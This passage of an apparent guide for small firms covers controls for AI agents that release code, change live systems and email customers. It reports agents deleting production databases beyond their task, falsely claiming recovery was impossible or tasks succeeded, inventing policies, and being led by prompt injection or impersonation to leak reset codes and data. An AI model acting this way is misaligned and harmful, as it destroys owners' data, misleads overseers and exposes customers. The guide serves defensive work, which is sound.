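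The damage was small. OpenClaw is not malicious, the editor extensions were unaffected and Cline found no evidence that anyone had accessed user data. However, Snyk, which has a security partnership with Cline, points out that an attacker could have sent harmful code to more than five million users. It is also not certain how the token leaked. Khan saw suspicious failures in the nightly jobs between 31 January and 3 February and presumes that whoever published the release had exploited the same flaw. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the unknown actor "reportedly" did so.

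If the token did leak by this route, several single changes would have prevented the February release:

- A triage agent that could read and label issues, but not run commands, would have given a stranger no way to reach the cache.
- A release job that downloaded fresh packages would have ignored anything the triage job left behind.
- A nightly token limited to a separate nightly package could not have published the ordinary version, though users of the nightly version would still have been at risk.
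- A credential that expired soon after each release would have been useless by 17 February.
- Testing the old token on 9 February would have shown that it still worked.

Cline has stopped using caches in release jobs, switched npm publishing to short-lived credentials and begun confirming revocation by checking the credential itself. It also promised a formal process for handling security reports. A small firm may have no separate address for these, so a researcher's warning could arrive in the support inbox, where an agent might reply and close the ticket. The firm should send any message that mentions a security flaw straight to a person.

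### Which controls two developers can use

Branch protection is a set of rules that the code hosting platform enforces on the main branch. The rules can prevent direct edits, require a pull request and block a merge until named tests have passed. They should also apply to administrators, since an agent using the owner's login might otherwise bypass them. The firm can then let an agent merge code, because the platform will reject anything that has not passed the tests and received the required approvals. The agent must not have permission to change the rules.

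A required reviewer must approve a change before the platform will merge it. On GitHub, the author of a pull request cannot approve it. If the agent opens the request through a developer's account, another developer has to approve it. If the agent has its own account, the developer who gave it the task can approve the request, so that developer may be the only human involved.

Two developers can accept that for ordinary changes but require the one who did not set the task to approve changes to payments, logins, the database, important tests and the pipeline. When one developer is on holiday, an urgent fix may have to go in with only one approval. The firm should decide in advance who may allow this, and the absent developer should read the change when they return.

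An isolated build job starts on a clean machine and shares no secrets, cache or files with jobs that handle less trusted material. Hosted build services usually provide the clean machine, but the firm has to check what the jobs share. The firm could also put the triage agent in a separate repository, with a token that can only read and label issues.

A release job can use a short-lived publishing credential instead of a stored key. To get one, the job proves to the package registry or hosting platform which repository and workflow it belongs to, usually through the OpenID Connect (OIDC) standard. Cline now uses OIDC to publish to npm. Harmful code inside the release job could still misuse the credential while it is valid, so the job also needs to be isolated.

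| Control | Would it have stopped the February release of Cline? | Cost to two developers |
|---|---|---|
| Branch protection | No, because the attacker published without merging anything | A short setup, and perhaps a paid plan for private code |
| Required human reviewer | No, for the same reason | Time on every change, and delays when one developer is away |
| Isolated build jobs | Yes, if the token leaked through the shared cache | Slower builds and some work on the pipeline |
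| Short-lived publishing credentials | Yes, because the old token would have expired | A one-time setup where the registry or host supports it |

A two-developer firm can use all four. If an agent reads strangers' issues or runs unapproved code, the firm should first isolate that job from its publishing credentials. If only the two developers can give the agent work, branch protection and the rule that cancels outdated approvals are the quickest improvements. Human review will take the most time over the years, so the firm can let the agent merge spelling corrections after the tests pass and save the developers' attention for code that handles money or customer data.

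## Agents that deploy software or change live systems

An agent can change production without merging anything. It can release an already built version of the program, run a database migration, or resize or delete a rented server. It can edit the domain settings that browsers and mail servers use to find the firm. It can also change business records, such as prices and stock levels, through the same connections the staff use. Some firms have an agent respond to outages, and that agent may need permission to do several of these things overnight.

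Code usually passes some tests before release, but changes to prices or settings often take effect without any. If an agent misplaces the decimal point in 2,000 prices, the shop sells at those prices until somebody notices. A wrong domain setting can make customers' email bounce, and other computers may keep using it for hours after the owner corrects it because they store a copy.

Even a change that works can be expensive. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a developer who asked a coding agent to set up a small development database on Microsoft's cloud service. The agent chose an enterprise-grade database at $375 a month. The developer found out six months later, from a $2,400 bill for a database that should have cost about $30.

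### PocketOS: nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs car rental businesses, including their reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026 it lost its production database to a coding agent, the code editor Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

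1. The agent was doing a routine job in the test environment when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the disk storage that the hosting company, Railway, attaches to a customer's program.
3. It looked for a token that would let it do this and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could delete storage.
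4. It sent Railway one delete request. Railway carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live data.
5. The backups that Railway kept with the volume disappeared too. The whole deletion took nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. It also listed the rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands without being asked. Nothing enforced those rules, because they were written as instructions rather than set as permissions. The reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of why the agent acted. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a later interview with Crane, points out that an agent can write a fluent explanation that has no causal link to what happened, and recommends relying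 on session logs. The advice is sound, though ServiceNow sells software for controlling agents.

On Saturday morning people arrived to collect their cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Firms that had signed up since the backup had no account in the restored database, but the payment system kept billing them.

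### What came back, and when

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. That matches what Crane knew when he published his account, about 30 hours after the deletion, but Railway restored the data on Sunday. According to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), Crane and Railway's chief executive both say the data was restored within 30 minutes after they made contact. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) dates Crane's announcement to Monday 27 April, which may only reflect a different time zone.

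PocketOS was therefore without its current data for about two days, and ran on the old backup for part of that time. Railway says PocketOS has all its data back, while Tom's Hardware says the data was recovered "apparently in full". No source reports a permanent loss. The lasting burden was the manual work, which presumably included merging the weekend's new bookings into the recovered data.

Crane, the founder, and Railway, the hosting company, still disagree about the backups. Crane cites Railway's documentation, which states that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Railway's Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion made the backups look unavailable on screen, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. It is unclear which copy Railway used. Either way, Crane could not reach it himself and didn't know whether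 it existed.

Crane and Abdelwahab also disagree about tokens. Crane complains that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab replies that narrower ones existed, limited to a workspace, a project or an environment, though the set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. Those limits mostly restrict where a token works rather than what it can do there, so a token restricted to the production project might still have been able to delete the production volume.

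### Which single change would have saved the data

The deletion became a crisis only because several conditions held at once.

| What had to be true | What would have changed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent met a credential fault | A working test credential | No deletion that day, but the next fault might have caused one |
| The agent could read the token | A password store or sandbox that kept the token from the agent | No loss |
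| The token could delete storage | A token that could only edit domains, if the host offered one | No loss |
| The token worked on production | A separate hosting account for tests, with no production token within the agent's reach | No loss |
| Railway deleted the volume at once | A 48-hour delay, which Railway's dashboard already had | Data recoverable within minutes of somebody noticing |
| PocketOS had no recent backup of its own | A nightly copy with another provider | Data recoverable, except for up to a day's bookings |

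Moving the token was the quickest of these, at perhaps ten minutes' work. The nightly copy would have been the most worthwhile, because it also protects against a careless developer, a failed disk and a dispute with the host. Crane also asks for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete by itself. An ordinary "type DELETE to confirm" prompt would do little to stop an agent, which could type the word itself.

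### Replit, DataTalks.Club and two lesser-known cases

The Replit case of July 2025 shows that an agent can also be wrong about whether data can be recovered. Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation* that the businessman Jason Lemkin had told Replit's coding agent to change nothing during a code freeze, a period when nobody may change the program. The agent deleted the production database anyway, then told him that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin tried one and got his data back. After an accident, a firm should ask the platform what can be recovered before believing the agent or letting it continue trying to repair the damage.

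DataTalks.Club, an online community for people learning data skills, lost its course platform in early 2026 while its founder, Alexey Grigorev, was using Claude Code with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform relies on a record of which resources exist. Fortune (2026) reports that a set-up mistake on a new laptop caused the automation to misidentify what was live, so it erased the production system instead of clearing up duplicates. The deletion removed two and a half years of records and their snapshots, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Grigorev's account, *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, describes how the database was recovered.

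Claude had advised Grigorev against putting a new website on the same infrastructure as the course platform, but the two ended up sharing it. Separate cloud accounts would have kept them apart. Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, in which Grigorev accepts responsibility, presents access boundaries as more important than blocking every dangerous command. If a firm blocks one command for deleting a database, the agent may still delete it through Terraform, a script or the host's website.

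Two posts on Railway's support forum describe incidents that didn't attract prominent attention. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, danniel-porto (2026) raised the alarm after an agent reported erasing a volume it had classed as corrupted. The agent had only proposed the deletion, and the proposal had been discarded, so the data was untouched. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, denseflux described an actual loss. The agent mistakenly connected a new program to the production database, and the program overwrote the data. The customer's cheap plan had no backups, and the forum's automated reply said that Railway doesn't restore data after actions of this kind. PocketOS got its data back from its host, but a small firm can't count on the same treatment.

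### How a failed step leads to a destructive one

In the PocketOS case, the danger arose after an error. When a model receives a message such as "access denied", it generates another step that might complete the task. Deleting something and recreating it is a common fix for configuration faults, and often the right one in a disposable test environment. The error message doesn't show that the same step would be disastrous in production. If a credential allows the step, the agent can take it within seconds.

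This explains PocketOS well and the other cases less well. A confused record caused much of the DataTalks.Club loss, and denseflux's agent entered the wrong database. But the pattern does appear elsewhere. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that searched for other tokens after a login error, and Yang and colleagues found that tool failures made agents more likely to pick powerful tools.

In November 2026, Ma, Li and colleagues tested whether agents drop a safety step when that step fails (*The Detour Is the Danger*, 2026). Each task required the agent to copy a file before editing it, scan a document before uploading it, or confirm its access rights before querying a database. The researchers ran seven models on 12 tasks, for 756 runs in total, and deliberately made some of the tools fail. They judged the results from the files, uploads and queries, not from the agents' reports.

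When the protective step failed, agents continued without the protection in 41 of 249 runs (16.5%). They did so in 9 of 247 runs (3.6%) when failures were random, partly because random failures hit the protective step less often. In 39 of these 50 unprotected runs, the agent still finished the task, so an owner checking only the result would have seen a success. The agents also skipped protections in a third of the runs without faults.

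Models varied widely in how often they dropped the protection. DeepSeek Flash kept it in all 36 runs with a targeted fault. DeepSeek V4 Pro dropped it in 7 of 36 runs when the service failed once and in 20 of 36 when it failed up to three times. Several of the models date from 2024 and 2025, and none was among the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages may overstate the risk with current models.

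The enforcement result depends less on the model. In a separate experiment of 864 runs, Ma and colleagues tested a check that blocked each sensitive action until the protection was in place. All 97 losses of protection happened in runs without the check. But blocking alone left many tasks unfinished. With the protective service down, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks when the check only blocked the action, and 21 of 33 when it also reported what was missing and how to supply it. A shop could apply this to migrations with a pipeline that blocks each one until it confirms a fresh backup, and shows the backup command in the error message.

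An attacker could exploit the same weakness without sending the agent any text. Overloading a shared backup or scanning service may make the protective step fail, and a filter that looks for injected instructions would miss the attack because it contains none.

In a May 2026 paper, Al Hasan and Biswas studied safety failures in everyday use of coding assistants. They collected 16,586 issues from the public GitHub pages of 13 models and tools, used three language models to narrow these to 789, and confirmed 547 safety failures by hand. All arose in ordinary work, and none required malicious input. The researchers rated 326 of them (60%) high or critical. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 40.4% of the incidents, destroyed something in 24.5% and got around an access control in 18.3%; some incidents fell into more than one category. Over 65% of the incidents occurred during bug fixing or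 set-up work.

In these reports, agents that should have stopped often altered the environment or claimed a success they hadn't achieved. Like the GitHub figures from Li and colleagues, the reports describe complaints, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that any one job will go wrong. The study also attributes many failures to how the model weighs its instructions, which is hard to establish from a user's description. The most useful finding for a small firm is that the reported failures were concentrated in repair and configuration jobs, which an owner is likely to hand over with broad access and little supervision.

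### Separate credentials and backups out of reach

The agent's test credential should not give access to production, and no production credential should be stored on the machine where the agent works. Separate hosting accounts are the simplest way to achieve this. Giving the test and production databases different names is not enough. Someone can check the separation by trying to read a harmless production record with the test credential and confirming that the read fails.

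A backup protects against an agent only if none of the agent's credentials can delete it. One arrangement uses a second account, preferably with another provider, that has read-only access to production and copies the data every night. Production holds no credential for the second account. The second account's recovery email must go to an inbox the agent can't read, or the agent could reset the account's password. Storage services commonly offer a retention lock, which blocks all deletions for a set period, such as 30 days. The firm should keep copies from several dates, because a backup made after a mistake will contain that mistake.

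A firm that relies on a nightly copy can still lose a day's orders. Many databases can also keep a running log of every change, and a firm that stores this log elsewhere can rebuild the database as it stood at 2:59 p.m., a minute before the accident. The log takes up more storage, and somebody has to learn how to use it. A shop with ten orders a day may prefer to retype them from the confirmation emails.

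The only way to know whether a backup works is to restore it. In a restore drill, a developer loads the latest copy into an empty database away from production and times the job. The developer then checks a count, such as whether all 212 of yesterday's orders are there. The test copy must have no working email or payment keys, or it may send real customers their invoices again. A drill every three months takes a few hours. Crane would have learned in advance from such a drill that his newest usable backup was three months old.

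### Delayed deletion and previewed changes

With delayed deletion, the platform hides the data when it receives the request and destroys it later. Railway now applies its 48-hour delay to requests from programs as well as from its dashboard. But a volume that an agent deletes at 4 p.m. on Friday is permanently destroyed at 4 p.m. on Sunday, before the office reopens, so the firm needs an alert that reaches somebody's phone. The firm can test its own host by creating an empty database, deleting it through the agent's connection and trying to restore it.

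The delay covers deletion of a whole volume or project. It does not protect against a program that overwrites records, as in denseflux's case, or a command that empties one table without deleting the database.

A preview can catch a mistake before it happens. Terraform can produce a plan that lists everything it would create, change or destroy, and Railway can hold changes in a list until somebody applies them. A program can check the list before a person approves it. The shop's pipeline could reject any plan that destroys a database, whoever asked for it, and require a developer to make that change by hand. If a plan passes, the pipeline should carry out exactly that plan, because a new one made ten minutes later may differ. Whoever approves a plan also needs to know what the names in it refer to. If production and the duplicates have similar names, someone in a hurry may approve the wrong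 deletion.

Vendors can also remove dangerous tools. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes a new version of Prisma, a database toolkit, that verifies each step of a migration and removes the reset command, which wipes a database so that a developer can start again. The firm still has to restrict the database credential, since an agent can send the database a delete command without using Prisma.

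### Staged release, rollback and the data left behind

In a staged release, the host sends a small share of customers to the new version and the rest to the old one. If the new version does well, the host increases the share. Automatic rollback returns everyone to the old version when a measurement crosses a limit, for example when more than 2% of checkouts fail in a ten-minute period. The limit should be outside the agent's control, so that the agent can't raise it to get a release through.

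Staged release works less well for a firm with few customers. Suppose the shop takes 200 orders a day and a fault spoils one order in 50. If 5% of customers get the new version, it handles ten orders a day, and the chance of seeing at least one failure on the first day is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. If half the customers get it, the chance is about 87%. A small shop may do better to release on a quiet morning, place a few test orders itself and watch the first real ones. It should also track a business measure such as the average tax per order, which would shift even though the wrong tax produces no error message.

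A rollback leaves the database as it is, so a migration can make the rollback fail. Suppose a release splits the customer's address into street, city and postcode. Its migration copies the old column into three new ones and deletes the original. An hour later the checkout slows down, and the host restores the previous version of the software. That version can't find the old address column and stops taking orders. Restoring a database backup from before the release would bring the column back but lose an hour of orders.

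Developers avoid this by spreading the change over three releases. The first adds the new columns, fills them from the old one and writes every new address in both forms. The second reads only from the new columns but still writes both forms. A week or two later, after a fresh backup, the third deletes the old column. Until then the firm can go back to the earlier version without losing an address. An agent can do most of the extra work, but its everyday credential should allow it only to add columns, not delete them, so that a developer has to run the final step.

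### Agents as first responders

Larger companies keep developers on call, so an alarm wakes whoever is on the rota. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that this practice has not adapted to agents writing most of the code. Tane wants agents to respond to alarms first, investigate, fix what they can, and page a person only for something new, with the evidence already gathered. Tane has founded a company on this idea.

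Anthropic's *Claude on call* offers some support. An engineer learned at 10 p.m. that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running, and Claude traced the problem to a setting someone had switched on that morning. The engineer would otherwise have expected this to take an hour. But Claude was diagnosing a problem in the test system, which is much safer than repairing production.

Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects agents to fix many outages but worries about what will happen when they can't fix one. Tane assumes that an agent will recognise such a case and call for help. Hochstein describes an agent that keeps trying, makes the fault worse and only then brings in people. Those people have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent did to it, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. Hochstein grants that a controller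 must be complex to handle a complex system, but argues that this complexity also makes its failures harder to understand. He compares the danger to aircraft accidents involving automation.

Hochstein's account is a forecast, and no documented outage settles the matter. The PocketOS agent improvised a repair without calling anyone, which counts against Tane's assumption, though it was a coding agent with no duty to do so. Both arguments are stronger in a small firm. If nobody is on call, a checkout that breaks at 3 a.m. may stay broken until nine without an agent. But if the agent makes things worse, there may be only one developer to fix it.

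The disagreement is mostly about authority to act, so a firm can take much of what Tane offers without the risk Hochstein describes. LeadDev suggests starting agents as advisers that receive the same alarms as the engineers and propose fixes but don't apply them. The shop could begin there and later allow a short list of repairs that are easy to undo, such as restarting the program, returning to the previous release where the database permits it, or switching off a new feature. The agent would get one attempt at each, and the runtime, not the agent, would then page a developer. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results worsened after repeated failures, which is a reason to keep the number of attempts low. The developer also needs a log of every action and a switch that suspends the agent's credentials, so that nobody has to compete with the agent during the repair.

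### Patches that cannot wait

All these precautions take time, but security fixes are urgent. In November 2026, outages hit several large American organisations. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Warner's office linked botched patches to the failure of an internal National Security Agency system and to outages at banks. AI tools had found so many vulnerabilities that staff were installing fixes faster than they could test them. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that teams can't always fully test every update because attackers exploit known flaws so quickly. He compared the disruption to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is better than letting the bridge collapse.

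The public evidence for the cause is still second-hand, and these organisations are far larger than a firm of twelve. A small firm faces the same choice with fewer systems and fewer people, and an agent that installs every update immediately makes that choice automatically. The firm can sort updates by exposure. A flaw in the public website that attackers are already using justifies a patch the same day, after taking a fresh backup and quickly testing the main tasks on a copy of the site. An update to an internal reporting tool can wait several days, as new package versions do. If an urgent patch breaks the checkout, the firm may be able to return to the old version with the vulnerable feature switched off, so customers can still buy and attackers can't use the flaw.

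## Agents that email customers

An agent that handles a firm's email may draft replies for a person to send, reply by itself, start campaigns to a whole list, or act on requests that arrive by email, for example by changing a delivery address or paying a refund. Each job needs different permissions, and the ones the agent holds may not match the job the owner had in mind. Google's permission for creating drafts in Gmail also covers sending them, whereas Microsoft has separate permissions for drafting and sending. An owner who wants only drafts should check which permission the agent holds.

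Products also make sending easier over time. Digital Trends reported that OpenAI began letting users send emails straight from ChatGPT drafts in June 2026. Users no longer have to copy the text into a mail program, where they might have reread it. Some products have no drafting stage, and My AskAI's vendor documentation, *Email assistant*, describes an assistant that sends its answers directly.

A wrong email is harder to contain than a wrong merge because the firm can't recall it. Customers also take it as the firm's word, no matter which program wrote it. Anyone can write to a support address, so a stranger can start the exchange and choose the words the agent reads.

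### Wrong recipients and other people's data

Email can disclose customer information to the wrong person for reasons beyond the four behind the misdirected café invoice. Two customers may share a surname, or someone may have copied a supplier into a long thread. A campaign that puts every address in the "To" line shows each customer the rest of the list. The first sign is often a reply such as "this isn't mine", which an agent may treat as a support question and close. The mail program should pass such replies to a person.

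The best control, as with injected instructions, is not to let the model choose the recipient. The program that sends the reply should also remove anyone copied in. Dartmouth's *Email Tool* describes a stricter version for the college's chat system, in which the model can email only the logged-in user. A shop has to write to many people, but it can limit each reply to the customer whose case is open. The Australian Signals Directorate cites an email assistant that has write access to any inbox as an example of excessive permission.

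The shop can send invoices and other documents as links that open only after the customer logs in. A link sent to the wrong person then reveals nothing, though some customers will give up on logging in and phone instead.

A reply can also go to the right person but contain someone else's data. This happens when a search returns two customers' orders, or when the agent keeps notes from an earlier case. A program can compare the order numbers, email addresses and phone numbers in each outgoing reply with the customer's record, and hold any reply that doesn't match. It won't catch a leak in ordinary words, such as "your business partner has already asked us to cancel". Limiting the agent's lookup tool to one customer's records gives better protection, provided each case starts in a new session.

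### Invented policies, prices and promises

In April 2025, the code editor Cursor was logging users out when they switched machines. When users wrote to support, "Sam" replied that this was expected under a new login policy. There was no such policy, and "Sam" was an AI (Goldman, 2025, *A customer support AI went rogue*). One of its emails, quoted by eWeek, described one device per subscription as "a core security feature". A timing fault on slow connections appears to have caused the logouts, according to The Register's report, reproduced in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*.

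The story spread quickly among developers, and some users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Cursor refunded the user who had raised the problem and began labelling its AI replies. Complaints that should have led Cursor's developers to the fault had been answered with a plausible but invented policy. A small firm that lets an agent answer fault reports should still count them, so that five similar complaints in a day reach a developer.

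Models tend to invent a policy when the firm's documents don't cover the question. An agent can also pass on a person's mistake. Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, citing the Canadian broadcaster CBC, describes a BMW dealer in Toronto whose chatbot, "Quinn", texted a customer an offer of $27,162.79 for his car, the amount he still owed on his loan. An employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to offer that amount instead of the dealer's actual price of $20,000. The dealer withdrew the offer, then honoured it after CBC asked about the case. Only the dealer's human staff now present such offers.

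Customers can also persuade an agent to make promises. The owner of a small British firm wrote on Reddit that a customer had talked a chatbot into a 25% discount, bargained the discount up to 80% and placed an order of more than £8,000. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI after chatbot gives 80% discount* relies on the owner's post and doesn't report how the dispute ended.

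The checkout could have enforced a limit on that discount. If it accepts only codes that the owner has created, it will reject any other discount the agent promises, though the customer may still demand the promised price. For policy questions, the agent can quote an approved page and pass any question without a matching page to a person. A filter can also hold replies that contain words such as "free", "guarantee" or "refund", but staff will have to read the held replies, including some harmless ones.

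### Who pays for a false answer

The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights, and the airline refused the reduction.

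Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told people. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. A firm that gives a customer a wrong answer may therefore be liable even if the same message links to the correct policy.

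The tribunal applied the law on negligent misrepresentation, under which a firm must take reasonable care that its statements are accurate, and the customer must have reasonably relied on them. Someone who spent an hour bargaining a chatbot up to an 80% discount would find it harder to prove that their reliance was reasonable. The decision leaves open how much a firm's terms and conditions could help, because Air Canada never produced the terms it relied on. It is a small-claims ruling and doesn't bind other courts.

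A German court ruled similarly on 12 May 2026, as DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) explains. A beauty clinic's chatbot had called its two doctors specialists, though neither held that qualification. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the clinic responsible, whatever data the chatbot had drawn on, and banned the claims. The clinic had already stopped the false answers with a new instruction and a word filter, which the court took as evidence that the clinic controlled the chatbot. Each breach of the ban could bring a fine of up to €250,000. The ruling was not final in June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the clinic may appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

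DLA Piper had found no similar American decision by June 2026. However, California's AB 316, passed in 2025, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable or whether someone else shared the blame.

These cases concern website chats and text messages, but a firm would probably find an email no easier to disown, since the customer has a dated copy. Labelling the reply as AI may not help, because Moffatt won even though nobody claimed that a person had written the answer. Since 2 August 2026, firms in the European Union have had to tell people that they are communicating with an AI. MME (2026), a law firm, says that a wrong statement about price or delivery can create a contractual obligation or lead to a fine. Insurers and regulators are passing the cost of invented answers to businesses, according to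 PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). An owner should ask whether the firm's insurance covers what its agent tells customers.

### Duplicate and runaway sending

A mail service can accept a message and then fail to confirm it. The shop's program treats the request as failed after thirty seconds and sends it again, so the customer gets two refund notices. If the same tool also pays the refund, the customer may get two refunds.

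An idempotency key prevents this by marking both requests as the same job. The program creates a label such as "order 4127, refund notice", saves it and attaches it to the request. The mail service sends the email and stores the label with the result. When the second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored result without sending another email.

The key has to identify the business event. If the program generates a new random key for each attempt, every retry looks like a new job. An ordinary program should create the key, because a model that rewrites the email on the second attempt may also produce a different key. For a campaign, the key combines the campaign with the recipient, so if sending fails after 600 of 1,000 customers, a restart reaches only the remaining 400.

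Some mail services don't support idempotency keys, and others discard them after a day or so. The shop can keep its own list, marking each email "sending" before the request and "sent" afterwards. If the program crashes between the two, the shop won't know whether the email went out and has to choose between risking a duplicate and risking that the customer gets no email. It might resend a delivery notice automatically but have someone check before resending a gift card.

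Keys don't help when the agent keeps finding new things to send. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects for loops that could repeat a costly step without an effective limit. The tool flagged 74 loops, and the researchers confirmed 68 by hand, in 47 projects. A quarter of the confirmed loops were retries with no cap.

That is about 0.7% of the projects, and the true share is probably higher, because the tool reads only Python code built on eight common frameworks and the researchers found seven cases it had missed. But they counted flaws in code rather than incidents, so the study doesn't show how often customers receive repeated emails. In 65 of the 68 cases, the likely result was a large bill or an overloaded model service.

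Its most useful finding for a small firm is that many apparent limits don't work. A loop that ends only when the model gives a usable answer may never end. In one NVIDIA project, the assistant asked the model to try again whenever its answer came back empty, with no maximum number of retries. A cap can also fail because it applies to each run instead of the total. Suppose an agent may send five emails per run, and a scheduler restarts any failed run every ten minutes. If every run fails, the agent could run 84 times between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. and send up to 420 emails without any run exceeding the limit.

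Hou and colleagues advise developers to cap steps and retries and to set timeouts. A firm that rents its agent can't change the agent's code, but it may be able to set daily limits in the mail service, such as three automatic emails per customer and 200 in total. Once a limit is reached, the service should refuse further emails and send an alert to somebody's phone. Warning signs are a sudden rise in the number of emails sent, or three emails with the same subject line to one address within an hour.

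An agent can also get stuck in a loop with another automatic system. For example, a shop's agent replies to a customer's out-of-office message, the customer's mailbox replies to that, and so on. My AskAI's assistant avoids this by answering only the first email in a thread. The limit is crude because a person has to handle every follow-up, but it doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

### Someone posing as the customer

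Anyone can put someone else's address in the "From" line of an email. An email also has a second sender address, the envelope sender, which mail servers use for delivery and readers normally don't see. Three standards help receiving servers detect forgeries, but each proves less than its users often assume.

| Standard | What a pass proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SPF (Sender Policy Framework) | The envelope sender's domain allows this server to send its mail | The "From" line may show a different domain |
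| DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) | The domain named in the signature signed the message, and nobody has altered the signed parts | That domain may also differ from the one in the "From" line |
| DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) | The domain in the "From" line matches one that passed SPF or DKIM | Who was using the mailbox, and whether the domain is a lookalike |

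Domain owners use DMARC to tell other servers what to do with messages that fail its checks. Many ask for no action, so a forged message can still arrive. The program in front of the agent therefore has to read the DMARC result itself and refuse to act on any message that failed.

*Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes what happens when firms leave out such checks. The research took a few weekends and earned more than $50,000 in bounties for reporting security flaws, which suggests that the firms took the flaws seriously. The article doesn't report how many agents the research covered, so it gives no failure rate. De Ceukelaire is also a founding member of Intigriti, a company that connects researchers with firms that pay bounties and therefore has a commercial interest in them.

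Some of the agents looked up a customer's account from the "From" line without confirming who had sent the email. In other cases the mail system did check the sender, but it took the address from a different part of the message than the agent did, so it approved one person while the agent acted for another. Some agents also copied their reply to an address that the sender had supplied, so a stranger could read the customer's data.

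The shop can close these gaps by having one program identify the sender. That program rejects any message whose sender is ambiguous and gives the agent a customer number instead of an email address. Replies go only to the address on the customer's record.

Even an authentic message may not be a request from the customer. An automatic reply passes every check but can repeat words that a stranger wrote to the customer, so the agent should never act on one. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire also describe a support screen that displayed quoted text in a stranger's email as an earlier staff message approving a $4,200 refund. An agent should look for approvals in the firm's own records and ignore any in an email.

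A customer who asks for a new delivery address, a refund to a different card or a change of contact details should first log in or enter a code that the shop sends to the address already on file. The shop should also limit wrong guesses per account, counting those made by email, chat and telephone together. The researchers got around some limits by writing the same email address in a different form, and they point out that a separate telephone line may start a fresh count.

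The shop should repeat the verification for each sensitive action. This makes things harder for honest customers who have lost access to their old mailbox. They will need help from a person, who also needs a rule to follow because an impostor will claim to have lost access too. A request for money within hours of a change of contact details is a strong warning sign.

### The firm's address and its shared inbox

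Many website chatbots offer to email the customer a transcript. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found some that would send it to someone other than the person in the chat. An attacker can influence much of the conversation, and can therefore use the transcript to send someone a message from the firm's real support address. The email passes SPF, DKIM and DMARC checks because the firm did send it.

The recipient has little reason to doubt the message, and the firm may first learn of it from an angry reply. A chatbot should send transcripts only to the confirmed address of a logged-in customer, or offer a download. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) advises small firms to ask the vendor how the chatbot verifies the sender before sending any email.

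The support inbox may also receive password-reset codes if the shop used that address to register for its social media account or parcel service. The researchers showed that an agent could follow instructions in an earlier email and send such a code to a stranger, which is a form of prompt injection. The shop should move those registrations to a mailbox that no agent reads, and clear the agent's memory between senders. A reset email that nobody requested is a reason to suspend the agent until someone has looked into it.

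The same article warns that some support agents index everything on the firm's website, including public comments. The researchers posted a comment about a promotional code that didn't exist, and an agent could then cite it as though the firm had written it. An agent should take its answers only from a list of approved pages.

### Marketing rules, data breaches and spam complaints

A campaign agent can break the law even when its emails are accurate. In the UK and the EU, a firm generally needs consent before it sends marketing to individuals, unless they are existing customers who bought something similar and had the chance to refuse marketing. Canada also generally requires consent. The US doesn't, but marketing emails there must include a postal address, an honest subject line and a working way to opt out, and firms must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. US penalties can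 exceed $50,000 per email.

If an owner asks an agent to "win back customers who haven't ordered since spring", the agent may break these rules by emailing addresses from the orders table, which still includes people who have unsubscribed. An agent can also turn a service message into marketing by adding an offer to an apology about a delivery. The mail service should hold the unsubscribe list and block every address on it, regardless of which addresses the agent supplies.

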